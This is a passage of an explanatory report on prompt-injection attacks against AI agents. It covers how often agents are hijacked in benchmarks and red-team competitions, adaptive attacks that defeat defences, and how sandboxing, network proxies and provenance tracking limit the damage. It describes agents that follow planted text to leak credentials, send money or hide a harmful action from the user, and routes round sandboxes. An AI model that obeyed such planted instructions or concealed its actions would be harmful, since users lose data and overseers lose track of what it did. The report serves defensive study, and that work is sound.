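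Instructions can also be hidden in a link's address, where a search of page text can miss them. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft report of 50 such cases, from 31 companies, in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking one of these links made the user's assistant store a lasting note to treat the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them.

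Even on public pages, the phrase searches would miss unfamiliar wording, disguised text, most languages other than English and instructions inside images. A site could also show planted text only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and send Common Crawl a page without it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. Careful attackers are the most likely to escape the count, so the scans probably make attackers as a whole look less skilled than they are.

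The two known injections that caused actual harm show what these searches can miss. In the Cline case, the planted text was the title of a GitHub issue that was later deleted, so a periodic crawl could easily have missed it. In the Grok case, a post on X written in Morse code led Grok to pass on a payment order. Common Crawl does not include most of X, and a search for English phrases would not have matched the Morse code. Google has left social media for a separate study.

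## Controlled tests of how often agents are hijacked

To measure how often agents are hijacked, researchers plant instructions in a test environment, where no real victim's data or money is at stake, and count how often the agent carries them out. These tests can show how often a well-made instruction would work, which searching the web for planted instructions can't. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because the tests differ in what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are switched on.

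### What a test consists of

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. It has 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. In a banking case, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill might also include an instruction to send money to the attacker. When the agent finishes making tool calls, a program checks the final state of the simulated bank to see whether the attacker received money and whether the agent paid the bill.

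It also matters whether the agent completes its tasks, because an agent that gives up whenever it sees something suspicious would get a perfect security score but be useless. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the attack success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes under attack, and the share it completes without an attack.

AgentDojo's planted texts are fixed, so developers have had years to prepare for them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks of this kind had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. A low hijacking rate under these attacks now mainly shows that a model resists old attacks.

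### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan AI paid people to invent new attacks in a three-week competition with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The organisers designed 41 scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers: 18 for agents that call tools in areas such as shopping and health care, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The reported success rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

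In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the participant's text. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. A program checked for the action, and a language model judged whether the answer hid it.

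Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Tool-calling agents were the easiest to hijack (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi.

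Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an "upper bound" on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they had to produce. A real attacker would have to find out or guess both.

The bound is less firm in other respects. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed would have succeeded more often, because Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in only about half of those. The participants also varied in skill, and a few of them found a large share of the successful attacks, so the success rate across all attempts is a poor guide to what the best of them could do.

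Attacks that worked on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked on the others too. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who can hijack the most resistant model may therefore need little extra work to hijack the rest.

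### Live accounts and long coding tasks

The competition's scenarios gave the agent a prepared conversation and one turn to respond. LivePI, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is closer to ordinary use because its agent works with live accounts. The researchers ran 169 attacks on OpenClaw with each of five models. The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

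| Channel | Attacks per model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of channels. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats, where OpenClaw labelled strangers' messages as the user's own. Without those chats, Opus's rate would be about 2%, but Gemini's would still be 23%. OpenClaw's labelling mistake accounts for most of Opus's total, while Gemini's 23% is mostly due to the model itself. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, and four repository attacks are too few to estimate a precise rate.

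Coding agents may read dozens of files and error messages in a single job. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, many small or old, on 40 such jobs with 56 attacks, whose goals included leaking credentials and installing a tampered package. The models ran in isolated environments with no defences. The attacks' average success rate over 26,220 runs was 19.6%, and for individual models it ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Models openly refused in at most 1% of runs. GPT-5 followed the planted instruction in 26.3% of its runs, often treating it as one more step the job required. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs, so a user who saw the finished job would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

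The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending cap cut many of its runs short. A language model used as a judge found successful attacks in 3.2% of them, but automated checks for concrete traces, such as changed credentials, found 11.4%. People who labelled a sample of runs found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues gave their agents a single tool that ran any shell command. They took 456 cases in which an attack had worked and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. The attack worked again in only 22.4% of cases. The products' more structured tools may explain much of this drop, but some of it could be chance, since attacks in the competition also often failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model they had worked on before.

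### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table gives figures from 2026, taken from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.8, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kurakin and colleagues cite the last figure from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

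| Model | What the attackers targeted | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Extra safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Extra safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents reading emails, web pages, files and tool results | Average over OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |
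| Recent Gemini models | The competition's scenarios | Replayed attacks from the competition | Under 1% |

These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own tasks and attackers, and a browser agent that opens arbitrary pages faces a different problem from a coding agent. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. In the coding test, the rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In the browser test without safeguards, it fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Switching on Anthropic's safeguards made a far larger difference than changing the model.

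Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next release, notes a further improvement. Models are clearly becoming more resistant, but it is harder to tell how much of that resistance would survive a new kind of attack. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of direct injections written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacking model. But according to Kurakin and colleagues, OpenAI also used GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so Sol may have done well partly because it was trained against the same attacker.

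### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker usually gains some of that knowledge by trying a text, seeing what the agent does and revising the text. Defences that look nearly perfect against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. According to Kurakin and colleagues, they raised attack success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. Zhan and colleagues had already defeated all eight injection defences they tried, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

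*AutoDojo* (2026) reports adaptive attacks on ten defences and finds that several still gave protection, especially those that restrict the agent from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one such defence, Progent, which controls the tool calls an agent may make. An ordinary attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The adaptive figure comes from a single hand-written attack, though, which may simply have been a poor one.

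A failed attack is generally weak evidence that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, tested its defence with an automated attacker. In most configurations, the attacker never had a success to learn from. The paper concludes that this result proves nothing about the defence's strength and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

In the most demanding recent test, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a group of 16 AI agents as the attacker. The agents shared notes on what had worked and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 simulated tasks. They tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request. In one task, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the user's agent record blood-pressure readings. Google's defences outside the model were off.

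The strongest attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, hijacked every model at least some of the time. It succeeded against Argon itself in 13 tasks within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. It succeeded in 90 tasks against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99 against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Attackers running on three weaker Gemini models never hijacked Argon within 150 attempts. An unchanged model can therefore become easier to hijack after its release, because attackers gain access to better models.

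Harmless goals make this test harder in one way, because the model's general tendency to refuse theft or destruction doesn't help it. An attacker trying to steal a password might therefore succeed less often than these figures suggest. Kurakin and colleagues still argue that an agent should never follow unrelated instructions from its tools, because several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful act.

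### Training on more attacks

Developers who find working attacks normally train the model on them, but a larger collection does not always make the model more resistant. In an experiment that He and colleagues reported in November 2026, two automated tools attacked the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. These attacks succeeded on up to 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's collection and up to 27.5% against the other.

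The test compared two trained models, so it does not show that training made a model easier to hijack than before. It was also small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the percentages amount to 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but in two of those three the gap was only one or two tasks.

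The explanation from He and colleagues is still plausible. An automated attacker is rewarded whenever an attack works, so it tends to reuse a successful trick with different wording. The collection of attacks grows, but the model learns to resist only a few tricks. By the researchers' own measure of variety, both tools stopped finding much that was new early in the process. When the researchers instead rewarded an attacker for finding new kinds of attack and also changed the training method, adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks.

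Training can also make an agent less useful. One version of the training cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to about 15%. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor also reports how many distinct kinds of attack it used and how the training affected normal work.

### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

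$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the competition's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, $p = 0.5\%$, an attacker with $n = 200$ attempts would have a $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have worked in about 30 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, but the most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios were much harder than others. Where the model reliably recognises an attack, hundreds of attempts may all fail.

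In Google DeepMind's test, attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 tasks within 150 attempts. If the chance of success had stayed constant from one attempt to the next, they would have hijacked it in about 26 tasks after 320 attempts. They reached 34, presumably because later attempts built on earlier ones.

Sending one text to many people creates another kind of dependence. If an attacker emails the same message to 200 users of one assistant, the same model processes every copy, so the attack may work on most of the recipients or almost none. The average number of victims could still match the formula's assumptions, even if most such mailings produce no victims and a few produce a great many. The formula also doesn't account for the vendor, who may notice the first hundred emails and block the rest.

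### Reruns of real incidents

The tests described so far use situations that researchers invented, but Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, in 108 versions. Almost every version has a matched control that keeps the task but removes the suspected cause. For an injection, the control replaces the planted text with neutral text of the same length. Five models ran each version three times without added defences, and a program checked the final state for harm.

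The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the suspected cause was present, and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the suspected causes matter, because a merely careless model would have caused harm in the controls too. The table shows the share of sessions with harm for three kinds of incident.

| Model | Injected instructions | Malicious component | No attacker |
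|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 29% |

Malicious components, such as a tampered skill or MCP server, did the most harm with every model. The user has asked the agent to install or use the component, so the agent follows its setup steps and tool descriptions as it would those of any other component. GPT-5.6 Luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three of its sessions. In two of the rebuilt cases, the model had almost no chance to avoid harm because a hostile mail server copied every message the agent sent.

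Injected instructions caused less harm than ordinary hazards for all five models, though only slightly less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The twelve rebuilt injection attacks on shipped products, including EchoLeak, caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Current models seem to have learned to resist many of these published attacks, since five of the eight that Wang and colleagues later reran worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. But the figure is also low partly because of how the attacks were rebuilt. In about a third of the logged sessions, the planted text never reached the model, and some versions lacked the feature that had let data out of the original product, such as automatic image loading. The attacks were also mostly static, so they resemble AgentDojo's more than Google DeepMind's.

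The researchers chose situations in which something had already gone wrong, so the rates do not describe agents in general. In these tests, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models.

### Why tests and the incident record differ

Testers have hijacked agents thousands of times, yet Wang and colleagues found only two injections among their 72 incidents of harm outside tests. These results can both be right because every test starts with planted text already in front of the agent. Testers can therefore estimate $p$, the chance that an encounter ends in harm, but not $E$, the number of encounters.

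Testers also know more than most attackers and can keep trying. They see how the agent responds to each attempt, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually hears nothing when the attack fails. This advantage is smallest for widely sold products with standard settings, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. Khan, for example, rehearsed the attack on Cline's issue-reading agent using a copy of a public project. An agent that a company has built for itself, with private tools and instructions, is much harder for outsiders to study.

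The incentives in these tests also differ from a thief's. A competition pays for any successful attack, and Google DeepMind's test counted even a pointless tool call as a success. A thief needs a hijacked agent that can reach something valuable, a way to turn it into money and a good chance of not getting caught.

Many tests also run without protections that customers have. Opus 4.8's browser results with and without safeguards show how much this can change the outcome, and most of the attacks that worked in INFUSE's simple setup failed against commercial coding agents. But such protection is uneven. Fendley and colleagues found thousands of GitHub workflows open to hijacking.

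The competition also adds to the evidence that injections can go unrecorded. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it, and participants carried out thousands of such attacks.

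## How sandboxed tool execution works

In Google DeepMind's tests, attackers hijacked every model at least some of the time, so a developer has to plan for an agent that follows planted text. Sandboxing limits what such an agent can do, using ordinary software outside the model. A hijacked agent can still propose any tool call, but the operating system blocks whatever exceeds the limits, however persuasive the planted text was.

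Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training reduces the likelihood, while a sandbox caps the damage, whether the failure comes from an attacker's instruction, a user's careless request or the model's own mistake.

Anthropic had learned from an internal exercise that training alone is not enough. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented the theft.

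### Access to named folders

A command normally has the same access as the person who runs it. When a developer's agent runs a test, the test program could open the developer's tax returns as well as the project's code. File isolation limits this access to a list of folders. The operating system checks every attempt to open or change a file against this list, including attempts by other programs that the command starts.

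Reading and writing are separate permissions, and a sandbox may limit one much more than the other. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can create, change or delete files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But they can read almost everything on the computer. This broad read access is convenient because programs rely on files in many different folders, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that it includes files with credentials.

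Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is stricter. The code it runs can see only its own settings and the folder the user has chosen. Cowork can also treat a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

Some files need protection even inside a writable folder. A project can contain settings that the agent loads when it next starts, or scripts that run automatically. A command that changes these could give itself more access the next time. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore block changes to certain settings files in writable folders.

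### Network access through a proxy

Egress control means limiting where a sandboxed process may send data. A common method is to block all network access except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the process's behalf. The proxy checks each requested address against a list, then connects or refuses. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect, which is why most database tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox.

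In Claude Code, the list of allowed addresses starts empty, and the user normally has to approve each new one. Its proxy also refuses hostnames that point only to the user's own machine, where other programs may accept requests without a password. Codex has a similar optional proxy, which blocks an address if one rule allows it and another forbids it.

Such a proxy usually checks only the address, because the contents of the traffic are encrypted, so it can't distinguish between downloading a program from GitHub and uploading a secret to it. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data out, and that a program may be able to disguise its real destination. A company that needs more certainty can run a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

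Agents that browse the web need a further check because a web address can itself carry data. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Google's Chrome restricts the addresses its agent composes to known public ones, which would exclude an address containing somebody's private data. OpenAI has safeguards against the same kind of leak, but cautions that they guarantee nothing else about a page and that it may still contain planted instructions.

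### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Without network limits, an agent can send anything it reads to anyone. File limits reduce what it can read, but the data it needs to do its job may also be confidential.

Network limits also need file limits to be secure. Without them, a sandboxed command could change a file that later runs outside the sandbox with normal network access, such as a script that runs when the user opens a terminal. Claude Code lets users switch off file isolation and keep the network limits, but Anthropic advises this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access. A project's own settings file can't switch off file isolation, since otherwise a hostile project could remove the file limits as soon as somebody opened it.

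Exceptions can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Users sometimes exempt a tool that doesn't work inside the sandbox. If that tool runs scripts from the project folder, the agent can write a script there and have the tool run it with the user's full access.

### What the sandbox shares with the computer

Developers enforce these limits in several ways, which differ in how much the agent's commands share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

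| Method | What commands share with the host | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and files as far as the rules allow | Claude Code and Codex on a user's computer |
| Container, which has its own view of files and processes | The kernel | Codex's cloud version |
| Virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer | The hardware, and any folders the user makes available | Claude Cowork |

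A flaw in the kernel could let a command escape from operating-system rules or from an ordinary container. When Claude runs code on the claude.ai website, it uses a container with gVisor, a program that handles most of the code's requests so that few reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who took full control of that kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

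Stronger isolation makes a product harder to run. The first version of Cowork kept the whole agent in a virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, partly because some need to work with other programs on the user's computer, and now treats them like any other software the user installs. A virtual machine also hides the agent from a company's security monitoring. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards but can't watch it live.

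### Credentials and tokens

If a secret never enters the sandbox, a command inside can't send it out. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine gets a single-session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only during setup, when the container downloads the software it needs. Codex removes them before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access.

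Some tasks require a credential. Claude Code can mask it by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to addresses the user has approved for that credential. The real value therefore never appears in the command's output or the model's context. To make the replacement, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each one.

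Putting an entire agent in a virtual machine doesn't achieve this separation if its credentials go in too. OpenClaw's developers argue that most agent software has this weakness because one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the means to run commands. OpenClaw separates a trusted gateway from the environment where commands run. The argument comes from its developers' comparison with competing software, but the technical point doesn't depend on which product is better.

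An agent can still misuse a credential it can't see. If the proxy adds a GitHub token to every request the agent sends to GitHub, the agent can do whatever the token permits. The token should therefore have few permissions and expire soon. A token that can only read one project can't be used to change it, and one that lasts an hour limits the damage if it leaks. The credential in the Cline incident had neither narrow permissions nor a short lifetime.

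### Approval prompts at the boundary

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask the user before crossing those limits. Codex can edit files and run tests inside the project folder without asking, but it asks before it changes a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

Asking for permission only at the sandbox boundary produces far fewer prompts than asking before every command. Claude Code launched with no sandbox and asked before each write, shell command or network connection. When Anthropic added a sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%. Fewer prompts should mean that people read each one more carefully.

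A permission prompt works only if the user can judge what it shows. Anthropic expects programmers to understand a shell command, but it doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, so in Cowork's first version neither the user nor the agent could make exceptions to the virtual machine's limits. Companies can restrict Claude Code in a similar way with a setting that refuses connections to unlisted addresses without asking the user.

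Codex users can also have a second agent review the requests that would otherwise come to them. It looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, destructive actions and lasting changes that weaken security. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. This saves the user time, but the decision again depends on a model.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers to always keep approvals on for third-party tools. Codex requires approval for any MCP tool call whose description marks it as destructive. But the tool's publisher writes that description, so the rule protects better against accidents than against a hostile publisher.

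### One planted instruction under four arrangements

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The project needs packages from the company's private registry, and downloading them requires a token that the developer keeps in a file in their home folder. The documentation of one package contains a planted instruction to send this token to an outside server. The agent reads the documentation and proposes a shell command to carry out the instruction.

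Without a sandbox, the command runs with the developer's full access, so it reads the token and sends it. The agent goes on to fix the test, and the developer may never notice the theft. An approval prompt could have prevented it if the developer had read the command closely.

**File limits only.** If the sandbox restricts only writing, as Claude Code's does by default, the theft still succeeds because the command only has to read the token. The developer could block the home folder, but then the agent couldn't download the packages. An exception for the token's file would allow both the download and the theft, since each involves a permitted command reading that file. Even if the token stayed blocked, the command could send out the project's source code.

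**File and network limits.** The proxy now allows connections only to the registry. The command can read the token, but it can't reach the outside server. Depending on the settings, either the proxy refuses the connection or the developer sees a prompt with an unfamiliar address. The token could still leak through the registry if outsiders can read what the agent uploads there.

The developer masks the token, so the command receives only a placeholder and the proxy adds the real token to requests to the registry. The packages download normally, and an attacker who obtained the placeholder couldn't use it. But the agent can still do anything at the registry that the token allows. If the token allows publishing, a different planted instruction could lead the agent to publish a tampered package without anyone seeing the token. A download-only token would prevent this.

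### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Both products can enforce most of these limits, but their default protections differ. The table describes the versions that run on a user's own computer, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder, temporary folder, added folders | Project folder and temporary folders |
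| Network access in the sandbox | No addresses allowed until the user approves them | Off until the user approves a command or changes the setting |
| How users can remove the limits | Leave the sandbox off, exempt commands, allow retries outside it | Choose full-access mode |
| Can a company enforce the sandbox? | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a list of allowed addresses for shell commands doesn't restrict the web tool. MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or similar enclosure.

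When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Normally the user has to approve this, but in a mode that skips permission checks, the command runs without approval. In that mode, sandboxed commands can also connect to any address the user hasn't forbidden. Users can turn off the retries and limit connections to listed addresses. By default, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

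Codex's network settings have a similar trap, because turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the proxy. Full-access mode removes both the file and network limits, and one command-line option removes the approval prompts as well. Web search is on by default but uses results that OpenAI has stored, so the agent is less likely to read a page an attacker has just planted.

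OpenAI does not rely on these defaults for its own staff. According to OpenAI (2026), employees can't select full-access mode. The company allows connections to addresses it expects Codex to need, blocks some others, including a site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Browser and personal agents

A browser agent acts on websites where the user is logged in, so it can do harm without running a command or opening a file. Its limits therefore have to cover which sites it can use and what it can do there. Parker describes Google's design for Chrome, in which each task has one set of sites the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The component that chooses these sites doesn't see untrusted web content. In December 2025, the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could read, click and type.

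Chrome's agent must ask the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the password. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message. This is a weaker promise than the one for banking sites, because Chrome only has to check a site's address against a list, while recognising that a click will complete a purchase is harder and Chrome can get it wrong.

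*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examines seven browsers and finds that their agents differ widely in how they handle the barrier that normally prevents one website from reading another's data. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack across this barrier on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and several other browsers met some of the conditions for such an attack.

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer, separate from the user's. This protects the files on the user's laptop, but the dot also works in apps the user connects to it, and since 2 December 2026 it can sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) says that the user approves each sign-in and that passwords stored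 in 1Password, a password manager, stay hidden from the model. Hiding the password prevents its theft, but the dot stays signed in until the session expires, and a hijacked dot could act in the account during that time.

OpenAI adds other limits for this reason. Users have to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, and OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking. Users can also decide whether a dot must ask before it opens a new site. OpenAI advises against the setting that always allows dots to open new sites.

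ChatGPT has a more drastic option called Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research to prevent data theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Someone with very sensitive data might accept that, but it removes much of what makes an agent useful.

### How far sandboxing is a standard

Official and industry advice, including from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, broadly supports limits outside the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI developers, recommends sandboxing, egress control and least privilege. It adds that security should not depend only on detecting attacks, because research on injection is still immature. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly advises developers to run the agent's code in isolated environments,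 such as virtual machines, and to allow connections only to approved addresses.

Six government agencies, led by Australia's and including those of the United States and Britain, have published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The US standards agency, NIST, has a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. Anthropic refers readers to both for matters beyond containment, such as governance and monitoring.

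Products vary more than the advice does. Two leading coding agents have opposite defaults, and the seven browsers handle the barrier between websites differently. The Frontier Model Forum calls current practices "an early but evolving foundation" and notes that many problems in agent security still lack standard tests. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes but complained that developers rarely document such products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Buyers told that an agent is sandboxed therefore still need to find out which of its tools run inside the sandbox.

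### Permitted actions and remote services

A sandbox can't determine whether the user wanted a permitted action. If the email assistant from the dental-appointment example has to send replies, the user must give it a sending tool and access to the mail server. A reply to a colleague and a leak to a stranger then go through the same tool to the same server, and the proxy treats them alike.

Narrower permissions help somewhat. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing email only to approved recipients. But the assistant then couldn't answer a new customer, and an attacker who had taken over an approved recipient's account could still receive the data.

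Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about lists of allowed addresses after a researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through the company's own service, which Cowork must reach to work. Anthropic had treated the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that address, including uploading files to someone else's account. Logs may not reveal the misuse, because they show only a successful request that the agent was allowed to make.

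A local sandbox also cannot control what remote services do. If an agent asks a cloud provider to delete a database, the sandbox on the developer's laptop can at most block the outgoing request. Once the provider receives the request, the outcome depends on the account's permissions. Strict file limits on the laptop do not protect a production database that the agent can reach with valid credentials.

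The service itself therefore needs limits too. In Workspace, its suite of office applications, Google limits Gemini's use of tools through a central policy engine. According to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), the engine can require a user's confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools Gemini may use in sequence. When a new attack appears, Google can change these rules through configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. A rule against sending mail after reading a stranger's message would have kept the appointment date private, but it would also block a reply the user had asked for.

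## Permission rules that depend on where data came from

A permission rule needs information about where the recipient's address came from to distinguish a reply to a colleague from a leak to a stranger. If the user typed the address, sending is probably fine, but if it came from a stranger's document, the stranger may be choosing who gets the data. Several research groups have built agents that record the origin of each piece of data and check it before a tool call runs. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

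### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this design, one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles a request:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls and how each result feeds into the next.
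2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model without tools. That model returns a value in a fixed format, which the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels.
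5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy, which allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels.

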